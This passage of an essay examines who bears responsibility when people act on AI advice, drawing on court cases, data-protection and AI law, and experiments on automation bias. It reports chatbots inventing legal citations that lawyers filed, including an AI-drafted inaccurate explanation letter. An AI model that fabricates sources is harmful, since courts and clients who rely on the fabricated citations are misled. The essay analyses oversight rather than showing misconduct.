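Lawyers have got into trouble more often. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2023. A lawyer in a lawsuit against an airline asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it produced six decisions that didn't exist. A colleague signed the filing without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but in US federal courts a lawyer's signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. He also found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, because they stood by the decisions after the other side and the court had questioned them.

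In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal judge in Wyoming divided the blame among three lawyers in 2025. One had drafted the document with his firm's own AI platform, and the other two had let their signatures go on it without reading it. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and the others $1,000 each. The other two had contributed only their names to the mistake, so their fines enforce role responsibility. They were also at fault, though, because their signatures meant they vouched for having read the document.

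The leading English case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which a junior barrister had put invented citations before the court. Prince, in *AI and the evolving risks to justice*, quotes the senior judge, Dame Victoria Sharp, warning of "serious implications for the administration of justice". The judges concluded that the barrister had either made up the cases deliberately or used AI, which she denied. Her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but they decided not to begin any, partly because there were open questions about the people who had trained and supervised her and given her the work. They added that courts in future cases would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had done their part to prevent misuse. This is one of the few cases in which a court has considered the working conditions of the person who signed the document.

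English regulators and courts have since tightened the rules. In May 2026 the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, issued guidance that treats the use of AI as outsourcing. A barrister stays responsible for the work, as she would if she passed it to another firm, and she should check it more closely where an error could do more harm. The court gave its judgment in *Cork v Smith* four days later. Mondaq's *The BSB Have Released AI Guidance. Should The SRA Follow Suit?* describes how the law firm Pinsent Masons misled the court twice, first with references that AI had invented and then with an inaccurate letter of explanation that it had also used AI to draft.

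Lancefield's *New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (2026) reports that the possible penalties for careless use of AI in the Administrative Court's 2026 guide are costs, striking out the claim, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, wants a single set of directions on AI use and sanctions for all civil courts. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) reports that the council would keep the main responsibility with lawyers and their regulators. The proposal is so far only a recommendation.

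Holding lawyers responsible for citing invented cases is usually fair, because they can easily check a citation and reject it. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether a case exists, and a firm is very unlikely to punish a lawyer for deleting a fake one. Because checking is so easy, the cases against these lawyers are poor precedents for advice that is harder to check. A "high risk" score, for example, can't be looked up, and it can be a reasonable estimate even for a man who never offends again.

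People who represent themselves are in a worse position than lawyers. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance says that they rarely have the skills to verify legal information from a chatbot, and that a chatbot may be the only source of advice they have. It also says that a judge who suspects that such a person has used one should tell her that she is responsible for what she puts to the court. The Administrative Court's guide applies to her as well. A court can't accept invented cases just because the person who filed them did so innocently, so it has good reason to hold her responsible for the document. But a judge deciding on a penalty should take into account that, as the guidance accepts, she probably couldn't verify what the chatbot told her.

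### The RISE Act

In the United States, a bill would protect developers from many claims over AI advice and leave the professionals who follow it liable. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It has not become law. (New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful models, is a separate measure.)

The RISE Act would give a developer immunity from civil claims when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses its product to serve a client and an error by the product causes harm. In return, the developer would have to publish and keep up to date two documents, a model card that describes how it trained and tested the model and where the model performs badly, and a specification of how it intends the model to behave. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection.

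The reasoning behind the bill is that a professional who knows a tool's limits can decide when to trust it. This is partly right, since a doctor who learns that a model performs badly on children has good reason to ignore its advice about a child. But a model card describes average performance, and the doctor has to decide about one patient. If the card gives an error rate of 5 per cent, she knows that about one recommendation in twenty is wrong, but not whether this one is. Herbert, the hiring manager in the example from Baum and colleagues, was in the same position, since he could not learn from the system's accreditation why it had rejected April.

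The bill also places no duties on the doctor's employer. To judge a scan independently, a doctor needs enough time as well as the information the developer discloses, but a hospital could allow her thirty seconds for each scan. As long as the developer had published its documents, an injured patient could sue only the doctor and the hospital.

### When a score counts as the decision

The rules above assume that a human made the decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, an organisation may have to show this, because the article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank that can show a person made the decision avoids the article's restrictions, so it has an incentive to have someone approve the system's output without reviewing it.

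Article 22 doesn't define human involvement, but European data protection authorities explain what it requires in guidelines revised in 2018. Oversight must be meaningful and not "a token gesture". The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Under these guidelines, the judge's role in version B would not count as human involvement. Criminal sentencing falls outside the GDPR, but an EU directive on policing and criminal justice has a similar rule.

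In the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read Article 22 as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, so treating the score as the decision met the second condition. The judges therefore didn't need to examine what the bank's staff later did with each application.

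The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by adding a human reviewer. But its test depends on how much people rely on a score, not on whether they could have judged for themselves. A lender's loan officers might have the applicant's papers, plenty of time and full authority, and still follow the score in 97 per cent of cases because they have checked it and found it right. The lender may well draw strongly on the score, so the score may count as the decision, even though each officer could fairly take the blame for a careless approval. The judges also gave no figure for how strong the reliance must be.

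Article 22 places its duties on organisations. A breach can bring a fine or a compensation claim against the bank or the credit agency, but the article doesn't determine whether the loan officer did anything wrong or help her understand the score. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. That right belongs to the applicant, who could therefore know more about the score than the loan officer does.

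### The British and Californian definitions

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). A minister can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could decide that a very brief check is enough.

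Whether a human made the decision now matters less than before. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, as long as they don't rely on sensitive data such as health records and the organisation provides safeguards. The person affected must be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The looser rule gives a British lender less reason to pretend that a human decided, but applicants have to ask for a human instead of getting one at the start.

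California's privacy regulator defined human involvement much more exactly. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must comply by January 2027. The rules apply if a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

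The second of these requires certain conduct as well as ability. The judge in version A, who had the file but didn't go back to it when the score surprised her, would arguably fail it. That result fits the purpose of the Californian rules, which is to protect the person affected, who isn't helped by a reviewer who could check but doesn't. It would be the wrong result for assigning blame, since the judge is to blame because she had the means to check and didn't use them.

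An earlier draft in California also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance as a key factor in it. The regulator dropped that wording in 2025. Under the final rules, a lender whose staff review every application properly is outside the definition, even if they almost always follow the score. Under SCHUFA, this reliance could make the score a decision. The Californian test is closer to the conditions for responsibility, because it depends on what the reviewer knows and does. It is also harder to enforce, because a regulator can count how often staff agree with a score but can't easily see whether they analysed anything.

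### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design and build them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring and recruitment, and those that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it.

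They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Statutes rarely mention a psychological weakness by name, but Article 14 does, with particular reference to systems that give recommendations. Awareness does not remove the bias, though, and a caseworker who knows about it may still have no other evidence to compare the score with.

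Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the "necessary support". Support could include enough time and a manager who tolerates disagreement, but the Act doesn't mention either. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can make exceptions for policing and border control.

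These high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until the duties apply, the AI Act does not require a court or bank in the EU that uses a high-risk system to ensure that its staff have competence, training or authority. Data protection law already applies, but only if the decision counts as automated.

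### Medical software and independent review

US law on medical software comes closest to making independent judgement a legal test. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so doesn't need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. It must support a health professional or give her recommendations. And it must enable her to "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

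FDA guidance, last revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies the criteria. It recommends that the developer state the software's purpose, the patients it suits and the information it uses, and describe in plain language how the software reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends that the software show the information it has about the particular patient and flag missing or unusual data. A similar display would have helped the judge in version A, who needed to see which convictions the tool had counted.

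The FDA also excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to review the software's advice and more likely to accept it. Few other legal tests account for the fact that someone can have all the relevant information and still be unable to use it.

The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient in one respect than the 2022 version, which expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A doctor can still reject that recommendation, but she has to think of an alternative herself.

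The test applies to the product and its maker's intentions, not to conditions in a particular clinic. Software that shows its reasons clearly will pass even if it is used in a hospital where doctors have forty seconds per patient. The FDA never examines software that passes, so the doctor may be the only independent person who checks its recommendations. The case for exempting the software depends on her doing so.

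### What the tests leave out

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, compares common assumptions about human oversight with what happens in practice. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but it gives a fuller list of what a human reviewer needs than any of the laws do. She needs training, relevant information, a working means of intervening, the authority to use it, and enough time for the task. For example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. She can override the system only if she does not fear explicit or implicit consequences from her employer.

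| Rule or paper | Competence | Information | Time | Authority to change the outcome | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SCHUFA judgment | No | No | No | No | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
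| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Mainly about the system | No | Yes | No |
| FDA test | Assumed | Yes | Excludes urgent uses | Assumed | No |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance | Basic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Supreme Court of India draft | Yes | Yes, but the officer can skip verification | No | Yes | No |
| EDPS paper (not law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most rows include competence and authority, but very few include time or protection from reprisal. One likely reason is that an organisation can prove competence and authority with documents, such as a training certificate and a job description. How long someone has for each case, and what happens to her when she disagrees, depend on how the workplace runs day to day. The EU's Platform Work Directive is an exception because it protects people from punishment for overseeing automated decisions about platform workers.

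The EDPS paper gives an example from Poland of how little formal authority can mean in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A regulator who checked only for formal authority would have missed these obstacles.

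The EDPS proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding on its own and organise oversight accordingly. This resembles the SCHUFA test, but it would require the deployer to improve the conditions of review, whereas a finding under Article 22 mainly determines which legal duties apply.

Several of the rules that make a particular person responsible require none of the five things in the table. A US lawyer's signature binds her no matter how little time her firm gave her. The Bar Standards Board's outsourcing rule applies to every barrister, including those with no say over the software their chambers buys. The RISE Act would require information from the developer but nothing from the employer. This does little harm to lawyers, because checking a citation is quick and they can usually refuse to file a document they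 haven't read. The same kind of rule is much harder to defend for a caseworker with a queue of scores and a daily target.

The two groups of rules also have no effect on each other. Suppose a benefits officer approves four hundred automated refusals a day, which leaves her about a minute for each. A data protection authority could decide that she contributed nothing meaningful and treat every refusal as solely automated. Her employer might then have to pay a fine and change its procedures. But her job description would still make her responsible for each refusal, and her employer could still discipline her if one of them ruined somebody. A tribunal might treat her workload as mitigation, but Article 22 does not require it to.

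## What independent judgement requires and how AI advice weakens it

Most legal tests for human involvement require relevant information and the authority to change the outcome, but people can have both and still follow bad advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Each participant assessed ten cases and rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. They always saw a chart of the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an algorithm's prediction as a percentage, its annotations of relevant data, both, or neither.

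Participants did well if they showed more concern for emergency patients and less for the others. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by over 100 per cent, even if the annotations didn't support the prediction. A fall of that size presumably means that participants were more concerned about the non-emergency patients than the emergency ones. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the prediction "swept everything else away". It appeared as a solid red bar on the same screen as the evidence against it.

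This is automation bias, and it means that having the evidence on a screen is not enough for independent judgement. We can divide the ability to judge independently into five parts, each of which an outsider could check.

| Part | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Information the system did not supply | Whether she can read the file, examine the patient or question the applicant |
| Skill at the task | How accurately she decides similar cases without the system |
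| Time | How long she has for each case, compared with how long an unaided decision takes |
| A view formed before the advice | Whether she recorded a provisional answer before she saw the system's |
| Grounds for the advice that she can examine | Whether she can see what the system relied on and how often it is wrong |

### Information the system did not supply

A reviewer who sees only the data the system used might notice that it weighed them badly, but she can't tell that something is missing. A nurse at the bedside usually knows more than the patient's record contains. For *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses in four hospital units to score their worry about each patient at the start of a shift and again whenever they noticed a change. Across 3,185 patients and about 31,000 patient-shifts, the nurses' worry predicted which patients would deteriorate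 within 24 hours. The participants in the Ohio State experiment worked remotely, so they couldn't notice anything at the bedside.

Developers can feed this kind of knowledge into the system. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use nurses' concerns as well as clinical data. A hospital would have good reason to adopt such a model if it predicted better. But once a nurse's worry has raised a patient's score, she can't treat the high score as separate confirmation that she was right to worry. She would need other information to check her judgement.

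A system can also affect what people notice in information they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary screening. But it suggests that people can rely on the absence of a prompt as well as on the prompts themselves. A hospital that only counts how often its staff reject a prompt would miss this kind of reliance.

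### Skill at the task

Skilled people resist bad advice better than beginners, but not reliably. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. These drops in accuracy overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also helped the radiologists.

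Using AI might also cause people to lose skills. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark possible ones on the screen. The researchers compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced such software. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the fall.

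A later Norwegian trial did not find any such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before the software, 26.7 with it and 27.2 after it. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with the software, then fell to 36.3 after it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was not really different from their first.

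The Norwegian trial is good evidence against the idea that a period of AI use inevitably damages skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The software did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, which may mean they hardly relied on it and so were unlikely to lose skill. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which are among those the software helps doctors find. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry but not an established effect, and a hospital could investigate it by having its doctors occasionally work without the software and recording how they do.

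People who learn their job with AI might never acquire the skills it requires. Crowston, who studies how software developers learn, told Scientific American that developers can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves. In endoscopy, however, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with detection software did better work afterwards. They studied only six doctors, so ordinary differences between individuals could have had a large effect on the result. The type of tool may also matter, because detection software only points at something the trainee must then examine and deal with herself, whereas a chatbot can write a program for someone who couldn't have written it.

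### Time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the effect of time pressure using seven short puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

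The experiment on time had 485 participants, roughly half of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and 46.9 per cent of those with unlimited time got it right, compared with 32.6 per cent of those with the time limit. Shaw and Nave then looked at participants who had consulted the chatbot at least twice. When its advice was wrong, they answered correctly in 20.4 per cent of cases with unlimited time and 12.1 per cent with the limit. When its advice was correct, the figures were 80.0 and 71.3 per cent, so people with the time limit and correct advice did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot.

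The time limit did not make people noticeably more willing to accept bad advice. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 74.6 per cent of the time without a limit and 72.3 per cent with one. Haste seems to have made them worse at working out an answer, although some of the difference in accuracy arose because the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer. These results support the FDA's decision not to exempt medical software for urgent uses, though as evidence of poorer reasoning rather than greater trust.

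They also suggest that a deployer can't ensure independent judgement just by allowing more time. People with no time limit still followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers they received.

### A view formed before the advice

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of constructing one's own. They distinguish it from using a tool strategically, as when someone does a sum on a calculator but still decides what to add up. In their first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and got 45.8 per cent right. Another 238 had access to the chatbot. They got 71.0 per cent right when it had the correct answer and 31.5 per cent right when it did not.

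Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the obvious ones and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Many who followed bad advice would probably have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot.

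Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence rating to 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. A person who feels sure of her answer has little reason to check it. She may also sincerely report that she judged for herself when she didn't, so a deployer shouldn't treat her report as strong evidence that she did. People can misjudge other effects of AI on their work too. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

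A person who forms a view before reading the advice has something to compare it with, but that isn't enough. The judge in version A of the burglary case had written down her own view, which would have helped only if she had treated its disagreement with the score as a reason to return to the file.

People in real workplaces do not inevitably surrender their judgement to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which only some specialists had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to tell from clinical notes which specialists had that help, and did little better than chance. They took this as evidence that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring, but it can't show that the doctors would have caught a serious error. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly sensible, the notes would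 look similar whether or not the doctors had checked those assessments.

### Grounds for the advice that can be examined

Some advice is easy to check. When colonoscopy software marks a spot on the screen, the doctor can look at it. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez proposes this difference as one explanation of why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested that explanation.

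Even with information, skill, time and a view of her own, a person also needs to know how often the system is wrong to judge how much weight to give its advice. She may be unable to learn this from her own cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Individual doctors might have become suspicious of the alerts, but they had no easy way to count the cases the model had missed. Only the hospital or the developer could have supplied that figure.

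### Explanations, training, warnings and rewards

A remedy for over-reliance should make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice. An organisation could easily achieve the first by telling its staff to distrust everything the system produces, but then it would lose the system's benefit. Few experiments report how a remedy affects the rejection of both wrong and correct advice.

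The usual proposal is to give people explanations of the system's advice, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In the Ohio State experiment, the annotations had very little effect on how concerned people were. Sánchez points out that different methods of approximating a system's reasons can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping people tell good advice from bad. This is a problem for the proposal by Baum and colleagues that a manager like Herbert needs the system's reasons, although none of these experiments tested the kind of reasons they have in mind. Explanations are most likely to help when they include a fact the person can check, such as the list of convictions behind the burglar's score.

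Training has done no better so far. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial to measure how far doctors rely on ChatGPT when it is wrong, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* presents the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use both ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional resources. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

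Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Only three of the second group's six recommendations contained errors, so the average loss on those three cases may have been about twice as large. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't help enough for a hospital to treat a training certificate as proof that a doctor can catch the system's errors.

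Warnings look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with the help of a newer version of ChatGPT, and again three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, this group saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers produced by averaging ratings from three other language models. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the plausible range ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

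The score covers cases with good advice as well as bad, so it includes any harm from doctors ignoring correct recommendations, and the net effect was still positive. But the result doesn't show how often the warnings led doctors to reject correct advice. Those rejections would matter more in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the recommendations would be seriously wrong. The traffic light is also a second piece of AI advice. It helps doctors see where to look harder, but a doctor who accepts every recommendation with a green light is relying on four models instead of one. If all four share a mistake, she is no more likely to catch it than before.

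Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, gives the clearest evidence on both sides of the trade-off between rejecting bad advice and following good advice. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92.2 per cent of the time compared with 87.6. Because participants got rewards and feedback together, we can't tell which had the larger effect.

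Feedback is hardest to provide in some of the places where people need it most. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy within days whether she was right, but a judge who refuses probation will never learn how the defendant would have behaved on it, and a recruiter rarely hears about the applicants she rejected. An employer can still reward accuracy by carefully reviewing a sample of decisions, but the reviewers need a way to establish the right answer without consulting the same system.

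Another possibility is an interface that withholds the advice until the person has entered her own answer. Goh, Bunning and colleagues used this order in an experiment with 50 American doctors (*ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, 2023; journal version, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, 2025). The doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, answered questions about risk and treatment, and then reconsidered their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. Recording each doctor's first answer let the researchers see how the advice changed it. But no group saw the advice at the start, so we can't tell whether answering first made the doctors better at rejecting bad advice.

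Asking a person for her own answer before showing her the system's advice still prevents her from adopting the system's view before she has one of her own, and it leaves evidence of what she thought. But it takes time, and a hurried official could enter anything just to reveal the advice. It also doesn't suit every task. Colonoscopy software has to mark a growth while the camera is passing it, so the doctor can't finish her own search first without doing the examination twice.

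### When most people make the same mistake

People who are able to judge independently but don't can be to blame. The participants in the Ohio State experiment might be blamed for this reason, since they could have read the chart more carefully. But blame normally depends on what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position, and if most careful nurses would have believed the red bar, a nurse who believed it did not obviously fall short. It is also doubtful whether an organisation can count on trained people to avoid a mistake that a display leads most of them to make.

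Common mistakes can still be careless ones. A whole profession might get into the habit of approving whatever the software suggests, and its members couldn't excuse themselves by saying that their colleagues do the same. Their blame depends on whether they could have done better by trying harder. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that effort explains some of the failure, because people rejected about twice as much bad advice when they had a reason to be careful and could see their mistakes, though they still followed more than half of it. Puzzles in an online experiment are very different from nursing, so these proportions don't apply directly there. The results do suggest that it would be unfair to blame every such error on laziness, particularly if the deployer knew about the pattern and kept the display.

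The experiments may also exaggerate how often people will follow bad advice, because the participants had little at stake. On the other hand, researchers usually include far more errors than a system would make in practice, and someone who uses a system that is wrong once in two hundred cases may stop expecting errors.

### When the system is more accurate than the person

Following wrong advice is usually a failure, but a person who judges independently can also reject advice that was right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through complex written cases with either conventional resources or those resources plus GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median scores were 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

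The researchers suggested several reasons for the gap, including poor prompts and doctors who dismissed correct suggestions because these contradicted their first impression. They didn't test these explanations. The trial was small, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later randomised trial did find a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4. Still, doctors may have done better by deferring, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to form their own view first, because the first impression that protects a doctor from bad advice may also stop her from accepting good advice.

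Suppose, for example, that a system is right in 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases and an official in 70, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 34 cases, and the system will be right in 27 of these and the official in 7. To do better than the system, she must overrule it only in disagreements where she is more likely to be right than wrong. Her general confidence won't help her pick these out, but information that the system lacks might, such as the news that a burglar can no longer walk.

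Good systems also make people less inclined to look for such information. Harvard D3 describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with help from better or worse AI. Recruiters with the worse AI stayed alert, spent more time on each application and verified its claims. Those with the better AI worked faster and delegated more. That may be sensible, since checking is less likely to find a mistake when the system makes fewer. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. However, people who defer will be poorly prepared for the mistakes the system still makes.

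People and AI together do better than people alone in some tasks. A Swedish trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. Sánchez reports that, among about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. This is a strong argument for using the system. But the trial measured how many cancers the radiologists found, not how they reached their decisions, so it isn't evidence that they judged each image independently.

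We should therefore distinguish a duty to follow good advice from a claim to have judged the case. Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors usually make diagnoses worse when they depart from a diagnostic system's advice. It could reasonably tell them to follow the system unless they have a specific reason not to. A doctor who then followed a wrong recommendation, with no sign that it was wrong, would have done her duty. But if she couldn't have assessed the scan herself, she wouldn't have reached the diagnosis independently, and the hospital shouldn't ask her to write in the patient's notes that she had.

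She would still be responsible for checking that the system had the right patient's scan, that the data were complete, and that someone had tested the system on patients of this kind. The hospital would answer for choosing the system and for telling doctors to follow it. Sánchez reports that Sokol, who writes on medical ethics, thinks clinicians should be able to justify following a recommendation on grounds other than the fact that the system produced it. The doctor could meet this standard by citing the system's test record. That record is a good reason to follow the recommendation, but it supports trusting the system in general and doesn't show that she examined this patient's case.

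Sometimes it would be more honest to let the system decide. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results at the time. It detected the disease in 87.2 per cent of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who didn't. An organisation that uses software this way can't use a specialist's signature to suggest that the specialist made the decision. It has to defend the software's record and decide how patients can get a second opinion.

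This reasoning works best when there is a fact for the system to get right. A patient either has eye disease or doesn't, and she probably cares more about a correct result than about who reached it. Sentencing is different because a judge has to weigh punishment, mercy and the victim's interests as well as the chance of another offence. Even if a tool predicted reoffending better than any judge, a judge could still have no reason to defer to it about whether a defendant deserves prison.

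## When disagreeing with the system carries a penalty

A person who has formed her own view of a case must also be able to act on it. Many deployers say their staff are free to depart from a system's advice, but an organisation can make disagreement difficult or risky without forbidding it. It can leave people no workable alternative, require extra paperwork or approval for an override, set targets that staff can meet only by following the system, or discipline people whose overrides turn out badly. Jurors can add a penalty that no employer planned, by blaming a professional more harshly for rejecting the system's advice.

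### No real alternative

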